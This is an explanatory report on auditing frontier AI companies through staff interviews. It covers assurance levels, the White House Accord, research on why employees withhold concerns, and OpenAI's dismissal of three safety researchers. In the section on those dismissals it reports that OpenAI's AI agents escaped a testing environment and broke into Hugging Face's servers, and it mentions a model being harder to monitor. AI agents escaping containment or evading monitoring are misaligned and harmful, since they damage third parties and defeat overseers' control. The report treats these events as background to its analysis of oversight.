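# Can interviews with staff reveal hidden safety problems at AI companies?

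## What is an interview-based safety audit of an AI developer?

An interview-based safety audit is an outside assessment of a company's safety practices that relies substantially on interviews with its staff. The companies discussed here build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best in the world. An auditor talks to the people who train, test, secure and release those models, compares their accounts with documents and test results, and judges whether the company works as safely as it claims to. Interviews are rarely the only evidence, but an audit counts as interview-based if some of its conclusions depend on staff having given accurate and complete answers.

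Such audits are new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of AI companies as of December 2025. Most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user and concentrated on what models can do. Comparatively few looked at a company's safety culture or how it makes decisions about risk, the subjects staff can say most about. The paper is a proposal as well as a review, and several of its many authors work for organisations that do such assessments.

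### Who audits AI companies

An "auditor" here is any outside person or body that assesses an AI company, including those that call themselves evaluators or assessors. METR, a nonprofit, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and has also reviewed a company's own risk report. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Commercial assessors and consultancies come from related fields such as cybersecurity and accounting. Law firms could also act as auditors, and so could penetration testers, who break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. No single organisation is likely to have all the skills needed, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors and take responsibility for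 the whole audit.

An internal audit team does related work from inside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that checks a company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. Such units are standard in listed companies and financial firms. The team is designed to have full access, which few outsiders have. Its members are employees unless the company contracts the work out, and Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. An engineer with a worry might trust an internal auditor as a colleague who understands the work, or distrust them because they work for the same company as the engineer's boss.

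### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Six large AI companies have promised to hire auditors within weeks, which makes how auditors work a pressing matter. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

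Deadlines followed on 3 December, though none for the auditors to finish. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees should meet by the same day, although the White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) says only that the companies "will aim to" hold those meetings.

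The January standards cover the companies' own controls, not auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't specify who may audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter rules on qualifications, but the Accord does leave these questions open. None of the dated commitments covers audit methods either, so under them a company could meet the December deadline with an auditor who never speaks to an engineer, or with one who interviews forty people the company has picked.

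### What only staff can supply

An auditor can draw on four main kinds of evidence: interviews with staff, model tests, documents, and access to the company's systems. Model tests measure what a model does under given conditions. Documents include policies, risk assessments, incident reports and meeting notes. With access to the company's systems, an auditor can read logs and records of computing use, and sometimes examine a model's internal workings.

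Gomez and colleagues class interviews as operational information, along with incident records and the outputs of internal testing, and separate them from structural information such as policies and organisation charts. This seems right, because an auditor can read a policy to learn how release decisions should be made, but to learn how a particular decision was made, they have to ask someone who was present or find a record that such a person wrote.

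Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use interviews to verify information, look into poorly documented topics, and find out how people make decisions in practice, as opposed to in policy. For example, if interviews reveal a habit of cutting corners in a particular area, this may lead the auditor to a missing safeguard in the technical systems. They also argue that an auditor needs to know who produced a document, and under what incentives, before deciding how far to trust it.

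Even when every box on a release checklist is ticked, someone who was there might tell the auditor that the team ran the last safety test on an older version of the model because the new one was not ready, that one reviewer asked for another week and lost the argument, and that two people still worry about the result. Skipped work is especially hard to find in documents because people rarely write down what they did not do.

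Staff are a poor source on other matters. For example, finding out whether a model can help someone write a working cyberattack requires testing, and an engineer's confidence either way is weak evidence.

Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a company's decision-making stays valid longer than assurance about its models, because attackers constantly find new ways around a model's safeguards while lines of authority seldom change. Brundage and colleagues accordingly suggest examining governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year. But Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so a yearly round of interviews would have to cover about three releases, and staff would be recalling some decisions from most of a year before.

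### The course of an audit

An audit starts by setting its scope, meaning the systems, risks and parts of the company the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company technically keep a commitment while serious risks go unexamined, so they want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they learn more. This freedom is more valuable when auditors interview staff, because an engineer may mention in passing a system outside the original scope.

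The company and the auditor then sign a contract that sets out what the auditor may see, whom the auditor may question, how to store the material and what the auditor may publish. Companies and auditors have mostly negotiated these contracts one at a time and kept them confidential, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

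In the lightest kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, the company gives the auditor an organisation chart and a list of key staff as a starting point for choosing interviewees. This is convenient, but it gives the company a good deal of influence over whom the auditor meets.

The auditor prepares questions, ideally from criteria fixed in advance. For evaluations in general, Brundage and colleagues favour writing down the questions and the measures of success before the results are in, so that the auditor cannot fit the test to the findings. An interviewer who followed this strictly could not ask follow-up questions, which are much of the reason for talking to a person at all, so in practice a fixed core of questions with room to depart from it seems sensible.

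Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to verify the results, but more detailed interview notes also make it easier for a reader to work out who said what.

The company sees a draft before publication and can correct factual errors, supply context and respond to preliminary conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to document those responses so that readers can see what the company disputed. The final report states the audit's scope, what was excluded and why, the auditor's level of confidence, and the conclusions with the reasoning behind them. The public may get a summary or a redacted version, while the board, the executives and sometimes regulators receive the full text. Of these readers, the executives are likely to matter most to an employee who spoke frankly.

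### Confidential and anonymous

Auditors can promise staff confidentiality or anonymity. A remark is confidential if the auditor knows who made it and promises not to reveal the name. For example, an auditor talks to a security engineer alone, keeps the engineer's name in a file that the company cannot open, and attributes the remark in the report to "a member of staff". A remark is anonymous if nobody, including the auditor, can tell who made it, such as an answer to a web questionnaire that goes to every employee, requires no login and stores no name, email or network address.

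A face-to-face interview can be confidential but not anonymous, because the auditor knows who is speaking. This lets the auditor follow up, ask where to find a document, and judge whether the employee was in a position to know. But the employee has to trust the auditor to be discreet and to store records securely. An employee who uses an anonymous form doesn't have to trust the auditor to keep their name secret, but the auditor usually can't follow up and may not notice if one person has answered five times. With either method, the details of an account can help identify its source. For example, if only three people worked on a test, an exact account of what went wrong with it narrows the source to those three.

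### How much interviewing an audit involves

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. Auditors can use interviews at all four levels.

| Level | Duration | Whom the auditor can interview | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Key staff, about governance structure and reporting lines | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
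| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Staff in safety, security, policy and product, about how decisions happen in practice | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All relevant personnel | Highly sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Staff, at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

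Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are rough. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for interviews. At AAL-1, the auditor learns who reports to whom and otherwise takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor asks people in different departments how a decision was really made, and can compare their answers with release checklists and records of who escalated what. At higher levels, the auditor can speak to more people with less notice.

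Even when a company gives auditors full access to its staff, employees may still not speak frankly. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose, at the highest levels, protected whistleblowing channels and bounties for employees who disclose theft or computing power that the company has not accounted for.

### Four reasons a problem stays hidden

Suppose that a company's test for dangerous biological knowledge contains an error, so a model that should have failed passes. An auditor spends two months at the company, but the published report does not mention the error. The error could have gone unreported in four ways.

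A safety problem may be unknown to everyone at the company. If a test's code contains an error and everyone believes the result, even candid staff could not report the error. Only technical work would find it, for instance if the auditor reran the test independently, as AAL-2 auditors are supposed to do with a sample of a company's evaluations.

An auditor may miss a problem because they never interview the person who knows about it. The contractor who wrote the test may have left, or the engineer who noticed the problem may work on a team outside the audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for audits that examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere, and a list of interviewees can leave out important people in the same way.

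An auditor may interview an engineer who knows about a safety problem and still not learn of it. The auditor may ask only about reporting lines, so the engineer can answer every question truthfully without mentioning the problem. Or the auditor may ask directly whether anything about the tests is worrying, and the engineer may say no despite being worried.

Alternatively, the engineer did tell the auditor about the problem, but the auditor misunderstood it, lost it among the notes or left it out of the report. Possible explanations include incompetence and money. The company usually chooses the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues point out that even an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may suspect that future work or continued access depends on it.

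Silence in the strict sense means knowingly withholding a concern from someone who could use it. In this example, only the engineer's "no" qualifies. Someone designing an audit still has to deal with all four causes, and they need different remedies. Promising confidentiality does not help with an error that nobody has noticed, and a perfectly random sample of staff is of little help if everyone in it is afraid to speak. When staff raise no concerns, an auditor cannot tell from that alone whether one of the four causes is responsible or the company had no problem to report.

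## Why do employees keep safety concerns to themselves?

An engineer who knows that a safety test is faulty but tells an auditor that nothing about the tests is worrying is behaving normally. Psychologists and management researchers have studied silence at work for decades, mostly by asking people in ordinary companies what they don't tell their bosses. They have found several causes, and an auditor needs to tell these apart because the remedies differ. A promise of confidentiality may reassure an engineer who fears for their job, but it does little for one who expects the company to ignore the warning.

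### Silence as a property of organisations

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about potential problems on a wide scale. In their model, silence develops collectively as employees swap stories, see what happens to colleagues who speak up, and come to believe that raising problems is dangerous or pointless. They expected silence to be more widespread in organisations that are centralised or whose managers differ demographically from the staff below them.

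The paper is theoretical, but surveys from the period are consistent with it. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

Interviewing more employees helps less than it seems to if they stay silent because of a shared belief. Suppose ten people know about a faulty test and each has a 20% chance of telling an auditor. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is about 89%. If they all act on a shared belief, so that either everyone speaks or nobody does, the chance stays at 20%. Real companies presumably fall between these two cases.

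### What forty employees had not told their bosses

The best-known evidence on what people withhold is a small interview study, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003). The researchers recruited 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. They worked in consulting, financial services, new media, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. One of the researchers interviewed each employee for 25 to 45 minutes, promised confidentiality, and asked about times when they had felt unable to raise a concern with someone above them.

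Of the 40 employees interviewed, 34 (85%) could recall at least one occasion when they had kept a concern to themselves. Only about half said they were generally comfortable raising concerns, and 23% said they were not. The topic they most often avoided was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Another 35% mentioned problems with how the organisation worked, including ideas for improving it, 27.5% mentioned pay, and 20% mentioned ethical or fairness issues. An auditor of an AI company is likely to want information on the first two topics in particular, since a rushed safety test is a problem with how the organisation works and often reflects on a colleague too.

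The table below shows the reasons people gave, and most gave more than one. The right-hand column is a judgement about audits, which the study did not examine.

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 | Would keeping the speaker's name secret help? |
|---|---|---|
| Own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% | Partly |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% | Yes |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% | Partly |
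| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | Yes, unless the other person guesses |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% | No |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | Yes |
| Worry about harming or upsetting someone else | 20% | No |
| Poor relationship with a supervisor | 20% | Partly |

The 85% figure counts people who had ever held something back, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how likely an employee is to conceal any particular problem. The volunteers were fairly young, and they knew the study was about speaking to superiors, which may have attracted people with relevant experiences to report. Milliken and colleagues thought that any wish to look good would have lowered the figure, because MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up.

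Of the 34 who had held back, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. This is encouraging for auditors in one respect, because when many people know about a problem, only one of them has to talk. It also fits Morrison and Milliken's claim that people learn silence from each other. One interviewee had seen a boss reply harshly to a colleague who raised a matter, and concluded that trying again would achieve nothing.

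### Fear of harm

In the interviews, more people mentioned fear of a bad label or a damaged relationship than fear of losing a job or a promotion. Milliken and colleagues speculate that a label could do lasting damage. Once coworkers think of someone as a complainer, they might trust that person less and stop including them in important discussions. The person would then struggle to get help from others, do their job less well, and eventually miss promotions. This can happen without any manager deciding to punish anyone, so a company could honestly promise not to retaliate and its staff could still have good reason to keep quiet.

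The survey in *Speaking Truth to Power Report 2019* (2019) also found that the strongest reasons for silence were fear of being seen negatively and fear of upsetting or embarrassing others. Junior staff were more likely than senior staff to say that fear stopped them from speaking up.

Feeling powerless also contributes to silence. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* summarises a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries. People who felt they had little power relative to others at work withheld more, but the effect was much weaker when they thought their supervisor was open to input. An auditor can't give a junior engineer more power, but can make it obvious that they want to hear bad news.

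Frightened employees may also overestimate the danger of speaking up. Milliken and colleagues cite research showing that people in a very negative mood more easily recall negative information, so someone who is afraid to speak up will tend to remember colleagues who suffered for it and forget those who did not. Auditors therefore have to address the risk that staff perceive, even where the company's record is good.

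### Futility

Ten of the 40 interviewees thought speaking up would make no difference. One, in the entertainment industry, said the problem was less in communicating than in his superiors' inability to hear him. Someone who believes this may stay silent even with nothing to fear, because raising a problem takes time and effort.

A larger survey, of 439 full-time employees, found the same pattern for everyday matters. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, a summary of a 2010 Harvard Business Review article by Detert, Burris and Harrison, reports that about a quarter withheld input on routine problems because they thought speaking up would be a waste of time, while about 20% withheld even small suggestions out of fear. Women and men held back equally, and education and income made no difference. The *Speaking Truth to Power* survey, however, found that fear stopped women more often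 than men, so an auditor can't reliably guess from demographics who is holding back.

Researchers have not settled whether more people stay silent because they think speaking up is futile or because they are afraid. SIOP's *The Bridge*, a research review for practitioners, notes some evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. The ranking depends heavily on how researchers define the categories. In the 2003 interviews, slightly more people cited futility than fear of retaliation, but far more cited fear if it includes fear of being labeled or damaging relationships.

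If staff at an AI company reported a weak safeguard last year and nothing changed, they may see the auditor as one more person to explain it to. Stronger confidentiality would not help much, but evidence that an earlier audit led to a fix might.

### Loyalty and the discomfort of bad news

Some people stay silent to protect others. A fifth of the interviewees worried about upsetting or embarrassing someone or getting them into trouble. One kept quiet to avoid making his predecessor, who was about to retire, look bad.

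Employees may keep quiet to protect a colleague, which auditors could easily overlook because most protections are for the speaker. An engineer might trust completely that the auditor will never reveal their name and still not want to report that a friend skipped half of a test. The engineer's anonymity doesn't protect the friend, who is still the person who ran the test. An auditor who can credibly say that the audit examines processes and won't blame individuals may have a better chance of hearing about the skipped test, although the company could still use the report to decide who was at fault.

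Even without a friend to protect, people dislike delivering bad news. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the "mum effect" in 1970. Milliken and colleagues attribute it to the discomfort of conveying bad news, and cite several studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. Hierarchy seems to make the reluctance worse. An outside auditor is not the employee's superior, and the bad news usually doesn't reflect on anything the auditor has done, so employees should feel less of this discomfort in an audit than in a meeting with their boss.

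### Unspoken rules

Employees often follow rules about what not to say at work without weighing the risk of speaking up, and they may never have questioned those rules. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, investigated such rules in four studies. They first interviewed staff at a large corporation and found detailed beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They then used a survey to test whether these beliefs existed more widely. In the last two studies, they developed questionnaire measures of five of the beliefs and found that the measures predicted silence beyond what other known factors explained.

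According to Edmondson in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, the interviews covered more than 230 employees from all levels, regions and functions of a high-tech multinational. These employees held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news. Fear of punishment for disloyalty can't fully explain their silence, because they hesitated even to suggest things that would help the company.

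*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary of the paper, lists the five beliefs. With some interpretation, they bear on an audit as follows:

- The boss identifies with the way things are done. A criticism of a release process will then sound like a criticism of the person who designed it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak. Early worries about a model are often hunches, such as a test result that looks too good.
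- Don't bypass the boss. Talking frankly to an auditor does exactly this, unless the boss has clearly approved it.
- Don't embarrass the boss. A published finding could embarrass them in front of the whole industry.
- Speaking up damages your career. This is the only one of the five that a promise of protection addresses directly.

Breaking such a rule may feel wrong rather than frightening. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". An employee who feels this way could sincerely tell an auditor that they are not afraid to speak up, and still withhold concerns. Asking staff whether they feel free to raise concerns will miss these employees.

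### When a problem stops looking like one

Over time, people can stop seeing a problem as a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to treat damage to the space shuttle's booster seals as a tolerable risk. When a team departs from its standard and nothing bad happens, the departure becomes the new standard, and the next departure starts from there.

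For example, a team at an AI company might normally spend four weeks on safety tests. Under pressure, it finishes the tests for one release in three weeks, nothing goes wrong, and it plans three weeks for the next. A year later it spends ten days. The newest members have never known anything else, so if an auditor asks whether the team has cut corners, they can honestly say no.

Sometimes staff know the facts about a problem but aren't worried by them, so they aren't strictly keeping a concern to themselves. Confidentiality and protection from retaliation wouldn't reveal such a problem, but factual questions or a comparison with old records might. For example, an interviewer could ask how long testing took for each of the last four releases.

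### Psychological safety

Research on what makes people willing to speak up centres on psychological safety. In an influential 1999 paper on work teams, Amy Edmondson defined it as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a colleague's plan. In HR Magazine she describes it as a climate where people can speak up and others expect them to.

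Edmondson traces the idea to her research on hospital nursing teams. In the best teams, nurses felt able to talk about medical errors and learn from them, while nurses in less effective teams kept quiet about the errors they saw. Counts of reported problems can therefore mislead, because a team that tells an auditor about six failures may well be safer than one that reports none.

Psychological safety also seems to help people speak up when they are unsure of their facts. Edmondson cites a study by Enno Siemsen and colleagues that found this effect in US manufacturing and service companies. This could matter a great deal in AI safety, where even experts often can't tell whether an odd result is a warning sign or a bug in the test.

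She distinguishes psychological safety from comfort. A team can have high standards and low psychological safety, with people anxious about speaking up while they do demanding work. She thinks this combination is far too common. So a company's technical excellence is not evidence that its engineers speak freely.

Research on psychological safety is extensive. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 independent samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. But psychological safety describes relations within a team or company. An engineer who feels safe telling teammates that a test is broken may not feel safe telling an outside interviewer.

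### Why outspoken staff may still be hiding something

Employees who speak up a lot hold back, on average, only slightly less than those who rarely do. A meta-analysis in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) estimated the correlation between voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding) at −0.15. If the two were simple opposites, it would be close to −1. A correlation of −0.15 means that how often someone speaks up accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how much they withhold.

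On any single issue, a person either speaks up or stays silent. But Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the paper, explains that when researchers add up behaviour across many issues or over time, the same person can do a lot of both. An engineer may raise ten concerns about testing tools in a month and never mention that the head of safety overruled a colleague. An auditor who meets this engineer will probably conclude that people at the company are very open.

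Voice and silence also have different causes. Voice depends more on perceived impact, the belief that speaking can change something, while silence depends more on psychological safety. According to Psych Safety's summary of the meta-analysis, which covered 162 papers, perceived impact accounted for 67% of the variation in voice that the researchers' predictors could explain, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. These are shares of the explained variation only, so they don't mean that a lack of safety causes 85% of silence.

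To explain the difference, Sherf and colleagues draw on a theory that people have one psychological system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats. In this view, employees speak up because they hope to achieve something and keep quiet because they sense danger. The researchers then followed a panel of employees for six months and found the same pattern. According to Psych Safety, impact and safety predicted whether employees later spoke up or kept quiet, but not the other way round. This makes reverse causation less likely, though an experiment would be stronger evidence.

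The finding somewhat weakens the case that futility is as serious a problem as fear, at least when silence means deliberately withholding something. People who think speaking up is pointless will volunteer less, but the things they deliberately keep back seem to depend mostly on whether they feel safe. To encourage voice, a Research Square summary for managers recommends telling employees what happened to their ideas, including why some were dropped. To reduce silence, it recommends protecting people from backlash and offering several ways to raise sensitive topics, including one-on-one meetings and anonymous surveys. An auditor who wants to hear both ideas and withheld secrets would need to use both sets of measures.

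Morrison reviewed the field in 2023. According to Psych Safety's summary, the most consequential finding in the review was Sherf and colleagues' result, because it means researchers can no longer explain silence by reversing the findings of studies on speaking up. The review also distinguishes suggesting an improvement from warning of a problem. Suggestions tend to leave people proud, whereas warnings, which are mostly what auditors want, make them more anxious.

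In *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, Lainidi and colleagues (2025) combined 84 studies with 34,975 participants and found that employees who kept quiet more and spoke up less tended to be more burned out. The combined correlation was 0.36, a moderate association, but it doesn't show which causes which. Burned-out people may lack the energy to raise problems, and keeping quiet about a problem may wear people out. If burnout contributes to silence, the weeks before a major model release, when staff may be exhausted, would be a poor time to conduct interviews.

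Research on why employees stay silent still has large gaps. In a systematic review, Peng (2026) calls the literature fragmented because studies tend to look at separate causes, motives or outcomes. Knoll and colleagues (2021) compared motives for silence across 33 countries and found links with several cultural traits, including how far a society accepts unequal power, but the relationships were more complex than researchers commonly assume. So an auditor could not safely apply one rule of thumb to offices in San Francisco, London and Beijing.

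### A simple decision rule

Milliken and colleagues compare the choice to stay silent to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs possible outcomes by how likely they seem. A stripped-down version for audits is that an employee speaks when

chance of being heard × value of a fix > chance of being identified × cost of being identified.

All four terms describe the situation as the employee sees it. "Heard" means someone acts on the concern. The value of a fix is its value to the employee, including any benefit to the public that they care about.

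In this example with invented numbers, an engineer knows that the final safety test used an older version of the model. They value a fix at 100 points and rate the harm of being identified at 60. In an ordinary interview, arranged from a list the company supplied, they see a 30% chance that anyone will act and an 80% chance that their manager will work out who spoke. The expected benefit of speaking up is 30 points and the expected harm is 48, so they say nothing. The table shows what happens when the audit changes.

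| Audit design | Term that changes | Left side | Right side | Result | Right side if speaking also hurts a friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interview | None | 30 | 48 | Silent | 58: silent |
| Confidential interview | Identification falls to 40% | 30 | 24 | Speaks | 34: silent |
| Anonymous form | Identification falls to 10%, being heard falls to 15% | 15 | 6 | Speaks | 16: silent |
| Enforceable protection from retaliation | Cost falls to 30 | 30 | 24 | Speaks | 34: silent |
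| Company must answer every finding publicly | Being heard rises to 60% | 60 | 48 | Speaks | 58: speaks |
| Confidential interview and public answers | Identification falls to 40%, being heard rises to 60% | 60 | 24 | Speaks | 34: speaks |

The last column adds 10 points for the discomfort of getting a friend into trouble. The engineer feels this whether or not anyone identifies them, so secrecy can't remove it. In this example, those points are enough to make each of the three designs that only protect the speaker fail. Different numbers would give different results, but if speaking has a drawback that remains even when the speaker is anonymous, an auditor has to offer some prospect of a fix to outweigh it.

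The terms also affect each other. A concern submitted through an anonymous form is less likely to be heard because the form rules out follow-up questions. A precise finding is easier for the company to act on, but also easier to trace to its source. If the engineer thinks nine colleagues know about the same problem, they may expect one of them to report it and see less value in speaking up.

Document sampling, in which the auditor picks records to examine, mostly doesn't depend on employees speaking up. If the test log shows the model version, the auditor doesn't need the engineer to disclose it. Sampling may also help a little to protect employees who do speak up, because a company that sees a finding supported by a log has less reason to look for an employee who disclosed it.

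The rule assigns no downside to silence, but an engineer whom an auditor asks directly has to lie or evade to stay silent, and many people dislike doing either. It also doesn't fit people who follow an unspoken norm without calculating, or those who no longer see a problem and so place no value on a fix. Nor does it fully match Sherf and colleagues' findings. In the inequality, more impact and less danger both make speech more likely in the same way, but in their data impact mattered mainly for voice and danger mainly for silence. The rule works best for a single disclosure, where a person either speaks or stays silent.

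### From the boss to the auditor

None of these studies measured what employees tell an outside auditor. Most are about speaking up to a manager, and the definition of voice in Morrison's 2023 review excludes whistleblowing to outsiders. How well the findings apply to audit interviews depends on whether engineers see an auditor as safer or riskier to talk to than a boss.

An auditor should be safer to talk to than a superior, because they don't set the engineer's pay, don't work with them every day, and didn't design the process being criticized. The 2003 interviews offer some evidence for this. Thirty-four people told a researcher they had probably never worked with about things they had kept from their superiors. The interviews took under an hour, and the researcher offered only a promise of confidentiality. But the researchers planned to publish only anonymous quotations labeled with a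 job or industry, and no employer would have to change anything. An auditor's report names the company and may delay a product the engineer's colleagues have worked on for months.

An auditor can also be more threatening than a manager. A manager who hears about a problem may fix it quietly, whereas an auditor's findings may go to the board, a regulator or the public. Speaking to an outsider can look disloyal in a way that speaking to a boss does not, and employees may worry about whether their contract allows it. Staff may find the auditor harder to trust because they have had years to learn how their manager reacts to bad news, but perhaps only an hour with the auditor.

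Most of this research relies on self-reports, which may be inaccurate because people forget what they withheld or describe their motives too kindly. When people report how safe they feel and how much they hold back in the same questionnaire, a bad mood that day can affect both answers and make the link look stronger than it is. Frontier AI engineers also differ from the part-time MBA students and nurses studied. Some have rare skills and could find another job quickly, which should make them more willing to speak up. Others joined a company because they believe in its mission, and might either speak up for the sake of safety or keep quiet to protect an employer they think is better than its rivals.

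The findings about colleagues and futility seem most likely to carry over, because a friend's embarrassment and a company's record of ignoring warnings don't depend much on who is asking. How much people fear being identified is harder to predict, because it depends on what the auditor promises, whether staff believe it, and what the company could do to them if they were identified anyway.

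## What does an AI lab employee risk by being frank with an auditor?

An employee who is frank with an auditor could lose their job, and with it shares worth several years' pay. They could also lose the trust of colleagues, or face a claim that they gave away trade secrets. Employees judge these risks partly by what happens to others. In October 2026, staff at AI companies learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its technical contact for an outside investigation.

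### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the hack. They had six days, and critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time and access, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). METR published its report in late August.

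Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI during that investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

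A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also deny leaking a story to The Information about a new OpenAI model being harder to monitor. Their individual accounts, in the letter and in posts on X, differ a good deal:

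- Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. He says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. He says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
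- Wang says the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she says, and its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni and Korbak go further and say that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. They repeated this to Roose and Newton on 23 October, in their first interview since losing their jobs (*Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, 2026).

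OpenAI said the dismissals of the three researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a company statement that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI told NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that they had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo predates the researchers' social media posts, and its author strongly agreed with their recommendations, which include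 embedding outside auditors in the company.

OpenAI's position seems plausible. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to guard. Safety researchers can break confidentiality rules even with good motives.

### What nobody outside has established

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Reports of OpenAI's position also leave some doubt about whether the dismissals were connected to METR. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link them to communication with METR, but OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

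The main disagreement is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies in real time. Both could be partly right. A company may have a strict written rule that everyone, including managers, ignores for months because following it would stall the work, and then start enforcing it. The three hint at something like this in their letter when they worry that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal.

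Retaliation means harming someone because they raised a concern, so whether these dismissals were retaliation depends on OpenAI's motive, which the public evidence doesn't establish. Wang's case is especially hard to classify because the reason she reports for her dismissal has nothing to do with outsiders. That reason could be a pretext, as she suspects, or the dismissal could be a security team's ordinary response to someone opening an executive's mail.

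### Why colleagues may go quiet either way

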